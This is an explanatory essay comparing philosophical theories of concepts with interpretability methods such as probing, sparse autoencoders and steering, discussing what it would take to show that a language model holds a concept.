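# Theories of concepts and what counts as finding a concept in a neural network

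## What is a concept, and what do researchers look for inside a model?

A concept is what lets a thinker or system treat different things as instances of one kind. Someone who has the concept of a dog can look at a poodle and a wolfhound, which look very different, and count both as dogs. Philosophers and psychologists roughly agree on this, but they disagree about whether a concept is a definition, a summary of typical cases, a label for something in the world, or a position in a network of other concepts.

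The disagreement now bears on AI research. Researchers in interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks, often report finding concepts there. In the best-known case, from 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found a pattern of activity in one of its Claude models that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Grindrod (2026) recounts in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* that when they amplified the pattern, Claude would talk only about the bridge and even identified itself as the bridge. Other researchers report finding concepts such as refusal or deception. Whether such a report is true depends partly on the experiment and partly on what a concept is.

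### The jobs that concepts do

Concepts are supposed to explain several abilities. One is sorting things into categories. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* gives the example of a person who considers Polaris, the sun, Jupiter and the Andromeda galaxy and picks out the stars. Another is drawing inferences. Someone who learns that an animal is a dog can conclude, without checking, that it breathes. People can also think an unlimited number of thoughts, including new ones, and the usual explanation is that they build them from a limited stock of reusable concepts. Finally, people share concepts. An English speaker who says "is red" and a German speaker who says "ist rot" express the same concept, and two people who argue about whether Jupiter is a star need a common concept of a star to disagree about the same thing.

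Few theories claim to account for all of this, and a theory that explains quick sorting well may explain combination badly. Theorists also disagree about the more basic question of what sort of thing a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) distinguishes three main views, on which a concept is a mental representation, an ability, or an abstract object such as the meaning of a word. Cognitive scientists mostly take the first view, and so, in effect, does anyone who searches a network for the location of a concept. That search could fail even when the network behaves as if it has the concept. The philosopher Daniel Dennett observed that we can sensibly describe a chess program as thinking that it should get its queen out early, even though its programmers know that nothing inside it represents that rule.

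### The definitional theory and its decline

Until the second half of the twentieth century, most philosophers held the definitional, or classical, theory of concepts. On this theory, a concept consists of conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient, so a thing falls under the concept if and only if it meets all of them. The standard example is bachelor, with the conditions "unmarried" and "man". Philosophers test a proposed definition by looking for counterexamples. "A four-sided figure" is too broad a definition of a square because it includes long thin rectangles, and "an unmarried male under 70" is too narrow a definition of a bachelor because it excludes unmarried men of eighty.

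The theory is appealing largely because it uses the same parts to explain how people learn a concept (they assemble the parts), how they sort things (they check each part against the thing), and what the concept refers to (whatever all the parts apply to).

Philosophers have sought definitions of courage, justice and knowledge since Plato, but hardly any proposal outside logic and mathematics has won wide agreement. The standard example is knowledge, which was traditionally defined as justified true belief. In 1963, Edmund Gettier described cases in which a person has good grounds for a belief that turns out true only by luck. Most philosophers accept that such a person lacks knowledge, but dozens of papers since then have not produced an agreed replacement for the definition.

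Psychologists have found that people are quicker to judge that an apple is a fruit than that a plum is. People also sort robins into the bird category faster than ostriches or penguins, which they sometimes leave out by mistake. The definitional theory is compatible with these typicality effects but doesn't explain them. However, the effects also appear for concepts with exact definitions, such as odd number, so a typicality effect alone cannot show that a concept lacks a definition.

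W. V. Quine's deeper objection was that nobody can distinguish definitions from other truths without arguing in a circle. A definition is supposed to be true by meaning alone, as "bachelors are unmarried" seems to be, whereas other truths about bachelors depend on how the world is. Without this distinction, nothing separates the conditions that make up a concept from everything else people believe about the things it covers. Noam Chomsky has replied that whether such a distinction exists is an empirical question, and Grindrod adds that non-existence is hard to prove.

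Jerry Fodor, who defended a version of the theory early in his career, later rejected it for further reasons. There is little evidence that children first grasp simple meanings and then assemble complex ones from them. Fodor also asked what remains when one part of a definition is removed. If "red" means "coloured" plus whatever separates red from the other colours, that remainder should be a possible meaning by itself. But anything that fits the remainder is already red, and therefore coloured, so "coloured" adds nothing to the definition. The theory still has defenders, among them Frank Jackson and Christopher Peacocke, but it is no longer the default.

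### Four other theories

Atomism departs furthest from the view that concepts are definitions. Atomists hold that the concepts behind single words have no meaningful parts, and that a concept's content does not depend on its relations to other concepts. On their view, a concept is the concept of a dog because of its relation to dogs, which they usually take to be causal.

Prototype theorists still think concepts have parts, but they drop the strict conditions for membership. They treat a concept as a summary of a category's typical members. A thing belongs to the category if it is similar enough to that summary, and membership comes in degrees. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch's experiments in the 1970s provided the empirical basis for the theory.

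According to the inferential-role theory, the inferences a concept takes part in determine which concept it is. For example, having the concept of a vixen means being prepared to infer "x is a vixen" from "x is a female fox", and "x is a mammal" from "x is a vixen" (*Conceptual Role Semantics*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, explicitly extends the idea to the role of a symbol inside a computer, and includes the effects the symbol would have had in different circumstances.

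On the differential view, a concept or meaning depends on how it resembles and differs from others. One ancestor of this view is the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure's claim that a word has its value through its contrast with other words. *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning* (2024) connects this claim with language models. In Grindrod's version for such models, a word's meaning depends on which words are its nearest neighbours, not on its absolute location. Both the differential view and many inferential-role theories are forms of holism, the view that a meaning depends on its relations to many or all other meanings.

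Researchers may not have to choose between these theories. Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis have suggested that a single concept may have both an atomic core, which determines what it refers to, and a prototype, which is used to sort things quickly. Edouard Machery argues instead that prototypes and the other candidates have so little in common that psychologists should stop using the notion of a concept.

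### Activation vectors, features and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. For each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called an activation vector. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so the vector after any layer is the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all the layers up to that point. Some of these additions come from attention modules, which carry information from one token to another, and the rest come from blocks that transform each token's vector separately.

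An activation vector is a list of numbers, often thousands of them, so it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction is a line through this space, and vectors can lie at different distances along it. A feature is a property that researchers hypothesize the model represents internally, and they often assume that each feature has its own direction. An early hint of this came from word2vec, a small language model from 2013. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues took its vector for "king", subtracted the one for "man", added the one for "woman", and got a vector close to the one for "queen". Similar arithmetic worked for "uncle" and "aunt", suggesting that one direction in the space might represent gender.

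The linear representation hypothesis generalises this result to all features in its strong form, and to many features in its weak form, saying that models represent them as directions. An activation vector *h* is then approximately a weighted sum, *h* ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is the direction for one feature and each α is that feature's strength in the current input.

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) gives a two-dimensional example in which the vector for "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and the vector for "jump" is [0.6, 1.8]. The sentence "dogs jump" has the vector [2.6, 1.5], the sum of the two. The amount of "dogs" in the sentence is measured by the component of its vector along the dogs direction, which is about 2.35. For "dogs" alone, that component is 2.02. The extra 0.33 comes from "jump", because the two directions are not quite at right angles.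 A sentence about jumping with no dogs in it would therefore still have a component of 0.33 along the dogs direction.

Superposition, the storing of more features than there are dimensions, causes interference of this kind. A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that overlap slightly. If models store features along these overlapping directions, that would explain why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, since the neuron is one axis of the space and many feature directions overlap with it. Superposition in models is still a hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites work showing that neurons can respond to unrelated things even when there are enough neurons for every feature.

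The same survey treats the linear representation hypothesis as a useful approximation. The weak form has good support, since simple classifiers and interventions along single directions succeed for many concepts, but the strong form has counterexamples. Even so, *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) observes that much interpretability work assumes the hypothesis, often without stating it. This assumption matters because a method that searches only for directions will miss or misdescribe a concept that the model stores in some other shape.

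Researchers look for features in several ways. In probing, they label a set of inputs, record the model's activation vectors and train a simple classifier, the probe, to predict the labels from the vectors. Dictionary learning starts without labels. A second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions in a large dictionary, and a person or another model then labels each dictionary entry, or latent, in words. In circuit analysis, researchers trace the connected components or features that together produce a behaviour. For example, a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas activates a Texas feature, which leads to the answer "Austin". In steering, researchers add a direction to the model's activations as it runs, or remove one, and observe how the output changes.

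Probing resembles prototype theory, dictionary learning resembles atomism, and circuit analysis resembles inferential-role theory. Studies that compare which items lie close together in different models resemble the differential view.

### Vehicle and content

Each of these techniques picks out something inside the network, but a representation also includes what that thing is about. Philosophers call the internal state the "vehicle" and what it represents its "content". On a map, for example, the lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, complain that researchers use the word "feature" for both. The forum post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples of this. Chris Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that "Features are connected by weights", which can be true only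 of something inside a network. Two years later, Nelson Elhage and colleagues gave "the color red" as an example of a visual feature, but red is a property of things in the world.

A unit's responses may not be enough to show which concept it represents. Suppose a unit in an image classifier responds to every dog in a test set. It might represent dogs, but if the set contains no hairless dogs and no sheep, it might instead represent fluffy things, and the unit would look the same in either case. Deception raises the same difficulty with more at stake. Philosophers commonly define it as intentionally causing someone to form a false belief. A direction that separates honest statements from deceptive ones might represent deception, but it might also represent falsehood, which also occurs in jokes, fiction and honest mistakes.

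Rebuilding activation vectors from dictionary entries does not establish what those entries represent either. Grindrod imagines printing every English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting each sheet into ten columns. Many columns would be duplicates, and a modest number of them could reproduce a great many words, but we would learn nothing about what words mean from a column they share. People can interpret many dictionary entries, which is some evidence that the entries are more meaningful than the paper strips. Successful rebuilding adds little to that evidence.

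A method can also correctly identify part of how a model represents a concept but miss the rest. For example, researchers have found a direction that pushes a language model towards or away from refusing requests. Barez and colleagues caution that the model may also encode refusal in other layers and other geometric forms, so the direction may not capture all of the concept.

Identifying a vehicle's content requires a theory of content, which explains what makes a state about one thing and not another. Some theories are based on the information that a state carries about its surroundings, and others on a match between the structure of the internal states and the structure of what they represent. Williams and colleagues also require a representation to help drive the system's behaviour, so information that a researcher can decode but that the model never uses would not qualify.

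Interpretability papers define "concept" in different ways. Barez and colleagues define it as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across contexts and may have no human name. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) defines it as a hidden variable in the process that generates text, with values that humans can interpret. Under the second definition, tense is a concept and "past" is one of its values, but a unit of information that humans cannot interpret is not a concept.

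A paper's claim that a model has the concept of deception is true only if some internal state varies with deception and the model uses that state. An atomist would also ask whether the state stands in the right relation to deception itself, and would not be much concerned if the model drew few conclusions from it. A prototype theorist would expect a strong response to a barefaced lie and a weaker one to a misleading half-truth. An inferential-role theorist would expect the model to be able to infer "he came to believe something false" from "she deceived him". On the differential view, the state should lie closer to the states for lying and fraud than to those for error and fiction. The same state could pass some of these tests and fail others.

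## Does a successful probe show that the model has the concept?

Probing most resembles prototype theory when it uses a common kind of probe that sorts new cases by comparing them with an average of old ones.

### How to build a probe

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, probed for truth. They took lists of simple statements, for example about which country a city is in, and labelled each statement true or false. They ran the statements through LLaMA-2 models and recorded the activation vector at each statement's final punctuation mark, where earlier tests suggested that the models gather information about the whole statement. They then fitted a classifier to 80% of the vectors from a list and tested it on the remaining 20% and on lists about other subjects. Researchers usually measure a probe's success by its accuracy on examples not used to fit it.

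The simplest classifier uses the difference of means. The researcher averages the vectors of the positive examples to get μ⁺, averages the negative ones to get μ⁻, and subtracts:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here θ points from the average false statement to the average true one. The score of a new vector *x* is θ · *x*, the sum of the products of matching entries. To get a yes-or-no answer, the researcher can set a cut-off halfway between the scores of the two averages. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the method to matched pairs of examples, so that the subtraction cancels whatever the two members of a pair share.

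Logistic regression searches instead for the weights that best separate the groups. It gives *x* a probability of being a positive example,

p(*x*) = σ(*w* · *x* + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ),

and adjusts the weights *w* and the offset b to minimise this loss:

L = −(average of log p(*x*) over positive examples) − (average of log(1 − p(*x*)) over negative examples)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the loss is largest when the probe assigns a high probability to the wrong label. The points where p(*x*) is one half form a flat boundary, and *w* is the direction perpendicular to it.

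*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) applies the same idea to concepts that a user defines by example. An analyst interested in stripes gathers photos of striped objects and a set of random photos, then trains a linear classifier to distinguish the two sets by the network's activations. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. The analyst then tests whether the concept affects a prediction. For each picture of a zebra, for example, the analyst calculates whether moving the activations slightly in the stripes direction would raise the network's output for "zebra". The concept's score for that class is the fraction of pictures for which it would.

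### Rosch's experiments

Rosch (1975), in *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*, asked 209 students to rate 50 to 60 members of each of ten categories, including fruit, furniture and birds, from 1 (a very good example) to 7 (a very poor one). The instructions explained that a retriever is a very "doggy" dog and a Pekinese less so. The students agreed closely. When Rosch split them randomly into two halves, the halves' average ratings correlated at 0.97 or higher in every category.

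Agreement about typicality does not explain what makes an item typical. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, took up Wittgenstein's suggestion that the things a word applies to may resemble one another as relatives do, through overlapping similarities with no single feature common to all. They had 400 students list the attributes of everyday items, 20 from each of six categories. For each attribute, they counted how many of the 20 items in the category had it, then added up the counts for all of an item's attributes to get its family-resemblance score. The ranking by this score closely matched the ranking by typicality, with correlations from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, and the five least typical had two. No category had more than one attribute shared by all 20 items, and such an attribute often applied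 to many things outside the category too, such as "you eat it" for fruit.

Rosch and Mervis also mapped five of the categories using people's judgments of how similar the items were. Items with high family resemblance lay near the centre. The more typical an item was of its category, the less strongly people associated it with other categories. So a good example of fruit is like other fruit and unlike things that aren't fruit.

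These results concern typicality, but prototype theorists also hold that membership comes in degrees. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural Categories*, asked thirty students in two sessions whether each of 540 items belonged to a category. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, but they disagreed about items of middling typicality, such as bookends, and often changed their answers between sessions. This suggests that the category has no sharp boundary, although students might answer the same way if there were a sharp boundary and they were unsure where it was.

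### How far the likeness goes

A difference-of-means probe has much of this structure. The average μ⁺ summarises the positive examples, as a prototype does, and subtracting μ⁻ makes a new case score higher the less it resembles the non-members. With the cut-off halfway between the averages, the probe classifies *x* as a member exactly when *x* is nearer to the average member than to the average non-member. Its scores also rank cases by degree.

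However, the degrees differ from typicality. On Rosch and Mervis's maps, typicality is highest at the centre of the category and falls in every direction. A probe's score keeps rising as *x* moves along θ past the average member, so the most extreme case scores highest. Moving *x* at right angles to θ leaves the score unchanged, even if *x* ends up far from every example. Theories of conceptual spaces avoid this problem by treating a concept as a region.

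Logistic regression departs further from prototype theory. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that the difference of means depends only on the centres of the two groups, whereas logistic regression finds the direction that best separates all the examples. The two methods can give quite different directions. Suppose a model represents truth along the first axis of a two-dimensional space, with true statements at +1 and false ones at −1, and another feature, such as how familiar the subject is, shifts each statement by a varying amount *s* along both axes. True statements then lie at (1 + *s*, *s*) and false ones at (−1 + *s*, *s*). If *s* averages zero in both groups, the difference of means is (2, 0), which is the truth direction, but it misclassifies a true statement with *s* = −2, which lies at (−1, −2). Logistic regression finds the direction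 (1, −1), which gives every true statement a score of 1 and every false one −1. It classifies perfectly, but its direction is 45 degrees from the truth direction. Marks and Tegmark use a similar case to argue for the difference of means.

Rosch's students rated robins and ostriches by their own idea of a bird, but with either kind of probe the researcher chooses the examples and computes the average, and the model may contain nothing that corresponds to μ⁺. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), vectors taken from language models generally allowed accurate categorisation, whether the researchers compared an item with a category average or with individual stored examples. The second procedure follows exemplar theory, a rival of prototype theory which holds that people remember particular cases and keep no summary. Since both procedures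 worked, success with averages is weak evidence that a model itself relies on them.

A more direct test would correlate a probe's scores with human typicality ratings. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) released digitised versions of the classic ratings, including Rosch's for 552 items. The closest comparisons so far have used other measures. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) tested whether models assign higher probability to sentences about typical members, using Italian categories. The models did well by the standard of past studies, which had found only moderate correlations with human judgments, but they did worse on categories for which people could name many members. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations* compared model-derived vectors with people's ratings of items on particular features and found a high median correlation of 0.817. However,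 a model can match people's ratings of how large animals are without matching their judgments of which animals are most typical.

### The pet fish objection

Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore argued that concepts cannot be prototypes because prototypes do not combine. People who understand "John loves Mary" also understand "Mary loves John", and the usual explanation is that each concept makes the same contribution to every thought it appears in. Prototypes do not seem to do this. A goldfish is an excellent example of a pet fish but a poor example of a pet, compared with a dog, and of a fish, compared with a trout. Someone who knew only the prototypes of "pet" and "fish" could not work out the prototype of "pet fish".

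The psychologist James Hampton replied that prototypes do combine, but by a more complicated process in which people pool the attributes of both concepts, drop those that clash and add others from what they know. Participants in his experiments left "cuddly" out of their description of pets that are birds, and added "lives in cages" and "talks", which belonged to neither concept alone. Hampton also found that people break the logical rule that anything in a combined category must belong to both concepts. He asked 36 people which of 43 activities were sports and which were games. Four weeks later, they judged which were sports that are also games, or games that are also sports. They included 54% of the activities they had earlier called sports but not games, and 25% of those they had called games but not sports.

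Hampton's results are good evidence about how people judge combined categories. They only partly answer Fodor and Lepore, because the added attributes come from knowledge of caged birds rather than from the two prototypes. A defender of Fodor can say that this knowledge helps people recognise pet birds but is not part of what "pet bird" means.

The sum of two probe directions can rank examples of a combined concept wrongly, even though the ability to add vectors seems like an advantage here. If θ₁ is a direction for pets and θ₂ one for fish, then (θ₁ + θ₂) · *x* = θ₁ · *x* + θ₂ · *x*, so a high score on one can make up for a low score on the other. Suppose a dog scores 5 as a pet and 0 as a fish, while a goldfish scores 2 on each. The combined direction ranks the dog, with 5, above the goldfish, with 4. Hampton's participants made a milder version of this mistake when they let clear sports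 count as games. Taking the lower of the two scores puts the goldfish ahead, but people judge a goldfish to be a better pet fish than it is a pet, and the lower score can never be higher than the pet score.

Evidence from actual models is mixed on whether concept probes can be combined. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), separately trained probes for concepts such as a text's subject and its sentiment were accurate on their own concept and at chance on the others, as a researcher would want before combining them. But *Explaining Explainability* (2024) shows that concept activation vectors can be entangled, so adding one may bring in part of another concept. Even negation causes difficulty. In the middle layers of a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities was nearly at right angles to the direction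 for the same statements with "not" inserted. A probe fitted only to the plain statements would therefore be of little use on the negated ones. The two directions aligned in later layers, so combination may work better at some depths than at others.

### Has the probe learned the task by itself?

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may learn to do a task that the larger model does not do. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on two tasks using ELMo, a language model from 2018. The real task was to predict parts of speech, such as noun and verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's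 selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate at identifying parts of speech, but the neural network probe is also very good at memorising noise, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They may be more accurate on the first layer simply because it makes individual words easier to recognise.

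*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unnaturally simple exercises in memorising, because they give a word like "love" a single tag when in real English it can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that looked the least selective on a control task, although other tests suggested the opposite. A low selectivity score is therefore a reason to investigate further, but is not enough on its own to reject a probe's results.

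Researchers still use the idea, often with controls designed to rule out a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which internal states from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer when transplanted. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat it, so position can't be the whole explanation.

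Comparing layers can also help. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports probes that recovered the correct answer to a sum with over 90% accuracy, even when the model answered wrongly. The two numbers being added were almost perfectly readable in early layers, but the probes predicted the answer well only in deeper layers. This suggests that the model had done at least part of the calculation, rather than the probes computing the whole answer from the two numbers. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) probed Llama-3-8B for concepts such as ambition. On short passages, a probe could detect the concepts from an average of the word vectors that enter the model, before any layer had processed them, though this stopped working on longer passages. Since the choice of words was enough to detect the concepts in short passages, the probe's success there is little evidence of what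 the model does with those words.

### Which concept did the examples pick out?

A probe may detect something real in the model that is not the concept its label names. In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) makes this argument using the philosophical distinction between a concept's extension (all the things it applies to) and its meaning. A researcher specifies a concept for a probe by supplying examples, which are a small part of the concept's extension. Many meanings fit the same examples, as with the unit that might represent either dogs or fluffy things. Quine similarly argued that in translation, pointing at examples never settles exactly what a word refers to.

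The problem is common in practice. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object in an image classifier. For each probe, they then collected its false positives, such as pictures without horses that the horse probe classified as horses, and trained a second probe to detect those. Although the second probes were trained without any positive examples of the concepts, they averaged 74% accuracy on the real concepts, compared with 81% for the original probes and 50% for guessing. Images of what the original probes responded to suggested a reason, since the car probe responded to roads and vegetation as well as cars. The first and second probes also had similar directions, but this is weaker evidence because the first probes were used to select the second probes' examples.

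Prototype theory does not make these errors harmless. Cars are typically found on roads, but Rosch and Mervis asked about the attributes of the items themselves. People also look beyond typical attributes. Children say that an animal born a skunk is still a skunk even after it comes to look and behave like a cat, whereas a probe that relied on appearance would call it a cat.

Räz proposes two remedies. Researchers can look for the same concept with several methods that have different weaknesses, and trust a result more when the methods agree. They can also build artificial datasets in which they control and label the intermediate concepts, such as body parts and textures. Marks and Tegmark show how well-chosen examples can help. In a 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated along one direction, and those of the form "x is smaller than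 y" along the opposite one. A probe fitted only to the first list could therefore be detecting something other than truth. Probes fitted to both lists generalised better to other subjects. But each added contrast rules out only the alternative explanations that someone has thought of. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from "commonly believed", a difference that could be crucial for a probe meant to catch deception.

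### Does the model use what the probe finds?

An accurate probe may read information that the model never uses, which Williams and colleagues would not count as a representation. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) requires more specifically that removing or changing the relevant part of a network affect its output as one would expect from the concept. Measuring a probe's accuracy does not test this, and Barez and colleagues hold that probing alone generally doesn't explain how a model works.

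Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how the most accurate probe can be the least informative about this. They probed Llama-2-7B for people's birth years, using regression, which predicts a number instead of a yes or no. Along each main axis of variation in the activations, the probe's weight is

weight = covariance with the birth year / (variance along the axis + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, an axis along which the activations hardly vary has a tiny denominator, so even a chance correlation gets an enormous weight. To test a probe's direction, Emneby and colleagues took a prompt about someone born in, say, the 1920s and replaced its component along that direction with the component for someone born in the 1980s. If the model uses the direction, its prediction should move towards the 1980s.

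| Direction | Error in decoding birth year | Error after the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Probe without penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Probe with penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Direction trained for its effect on the output | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The probe without a penalty decoded birth years best, but replacing its component did no better than leaving the model alone. Some of its apparent accuracy came from testing it on the same 8,000 prompts used to fit it. That cannot fully explain this mismatch, which also occurred in a toy model whose data included every possible input. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by its effect on interventions rather than on the probe's accuracy.

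A probe can also score clearly above chance without finding anything the model uses. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) looked for a direction behind models' tendency to give up an answer under pressure. In three models, the probes scored 0.632, 0.710 and 0.778. Removing the direction changed nothing in the first two models, although the first model's probe was clearly better than chance. In the third, removing it reduced the number of abandoned answers by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to set a threshold, but they show why a statistically significant probe score is weak evidence that the model uses what the probe found.

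Probes with similar accuracy can find directions that differ in how much they affect a model's output. Marks and Tegmark added their truth directions to a model's activations while it judged whether Spanish words had been translated correctly. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model becomes as confident that a false statement is true as it normally is for a true statement, or the reverse. In the 13-billion-parameter model, directions fitted to statements about cities scored 0.77 and 0.90 with the difference of means, but only 0.13 and 0.19 with logistic regression, though both kinds of probe were about equally accurate. The gap nearly vanished in the 70-billion-parameter model, so the choice of method may matter less in larger models.

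A direction that passes this test may still not represent the concept. Marks and Tegmark fitted a difference-of-means direction to text labelled as likely or unlikely, with no labels for truth. In the smaller model, it scored 0.70 and 0.54 on the test, well above the logistic regression direction for truth. True statements in the Spanish list were also usually the more likely ones, with a correlation of 0.95, so changing the model's verdicts on that list could not show whether the direction represented truth or likelihood.

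## Does a learned dictionary of features treat concepts as atoms?

A probe can find only a concept that a researcher has already thought of and illustrated with examples. Dictionary learning needs no such examples, so it might find concepts that nobody thought to look for. The resulting list of labelled directions looks like an inventory of the model's concepts, but it may not be one.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) explained why they wanted such a list. They studied a small language model in which a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They saw no way to understand larger models without splitting their activity into independent components, "each of which we can understand on its own". They were describing what researchers need. That doesn't commit them to atomism, despite the similar wording,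 because atomism is a claim about what gives concepts their content.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a network with two parts. The encoder takes an activation vector *x* and calculates a strength for each latent *i*:

fᵢ(*x*) = max(0, *w*ᵢ · *x* + bᵢ)

The weights *w*ᵢ determine which vectors the latent responds to, and the offset bᵢ works like a threshold. If the sum is negative, the latent is off. The decoder then tries to rebuild *x* by adding up the directions *d*ᵢ of the active latents, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant vector *c*:

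*x̂* = *c* + f₁(*x*)*d*₁ + f₂(*x*)*d*₂ + …

Training adjusts all the weights, offsets and directions to minimise the average of this loss:

L = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ (f₁(*x*)‖*d*₁‖ + f₂(*x*)‖*d*₂‖ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with the latents' activity, is weighted by λ, and pushes most latents to zero on any given input. The penalty includes the length of each direction because training could otherwise reduce it by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

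The loss has no term for meaning. In the earlier example, "dogs jump" has the vector [2.6, 1.5]. A dictionary with one direction for "dogs" and another for "jump" can rebuild this vector exactly, with a penalty of (2.02 + 1.90)λ = 3.92λ. A dictionary with a single entry for "dogs jump" can do the same with a penalty of only 3.00λ. If the phrase is common and the dictionary has a spare entry, a compound entry gives a lower loss, even though "dogs" and "jump" are the more basic meanings.

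After training, a researcher or another language model reads the texts on which a latent is most active and labels the latent with a short description of what those texts have in common. The label is therefore a hypothesis about the latent, and nothing in the autoencoder tests it.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million latents. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Another latent in that dictionary responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

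Its label could be wrong because the latent is sometimes active when the bridge is absent (so it isn't specific) or inactive when the bridge is present (so it isn't sensitive). To measure specificity, Templeton and colleagues took roughly 1,000 activations and asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to score how well the label fitted each text, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The label fitted texts with strong activations very well, but the latent was also more weakly active for similar bridges, other San Francisco landmarks and monuments elsewhere. This might mean that the model was less confident that the bridge was present, that the latent responds most to central examples and less to related ones (much as a prototype would), or that the label is slightly off.

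A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects that most of the latent's activations are unrelated to the bridge, so naming it after the examples that activate it most strongly gives a false sense of security. Templeton and colleagues were less worried about weak activations, because the strong ones have the most effect on the model's behaviour.

They tested sensitivity much less, since they had no unbiased way of generating texts about a concept. They gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, and each time this latent was the most active on average. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, later tested sensitivity on a large scale by having language models write new texts with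 the same properties as the ones that activate a latent, then checking whether the latent activated. Many latents that were easy to interpret had low sensitivity, and average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. Human raters confirmed that the texts the latents missed resembled the originals.

Templeton and colleagues also steered the model by fixing the bridge latent at ten times its normal maximum, which made Claude identify itself as the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain that steering adds evidence that the model uses the latent. Sensitivity alone would leave open whether the latent stood for bridges or famous landmarks in general, and specificity narrows it to this bridge. But even a specific latent might be only a by-product, because any system that predicts text well will have internal states that correlate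 with what the text is about. Grindrod considers such steering rather artificial, because it pushes a latent to levels it would not usually reach and often makes the model produce nonsense, but accepts the successful cases as evidence of a causal role.

### Fodor's atomism

Fodor (1998) argued in *Concepts* that having one concept hardly ever requires having any other. The exceptions are concepts such as brown cow, which obviously contain others. He combined this with a causal account of content, on which a mental representation R expresses a property P if it is a law that things with P cause R to occur in certain circumstances. He left those circumstances for others to specify. Horsey (2006), in *The Content and Acquisition of Lexical Concepts*, stresses that these lawlike relations between mind and world are supposed to make up all of a concept's content.

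A person's inferences therefore contribute nothing to a concept's content. Fodor treated the fact that all bachelors are necessarily unmarried as a fact about the property of being a bachelor, so on his view someone could have the concept of a bachelor without having the concept of being unmarried. According to *Atomism, Pluralism, and Conceptual Content*, an atomist can even allow that a concept is still the concept of a watch when it plays an almost arbitrarily bizarre role in a person's beliefs.

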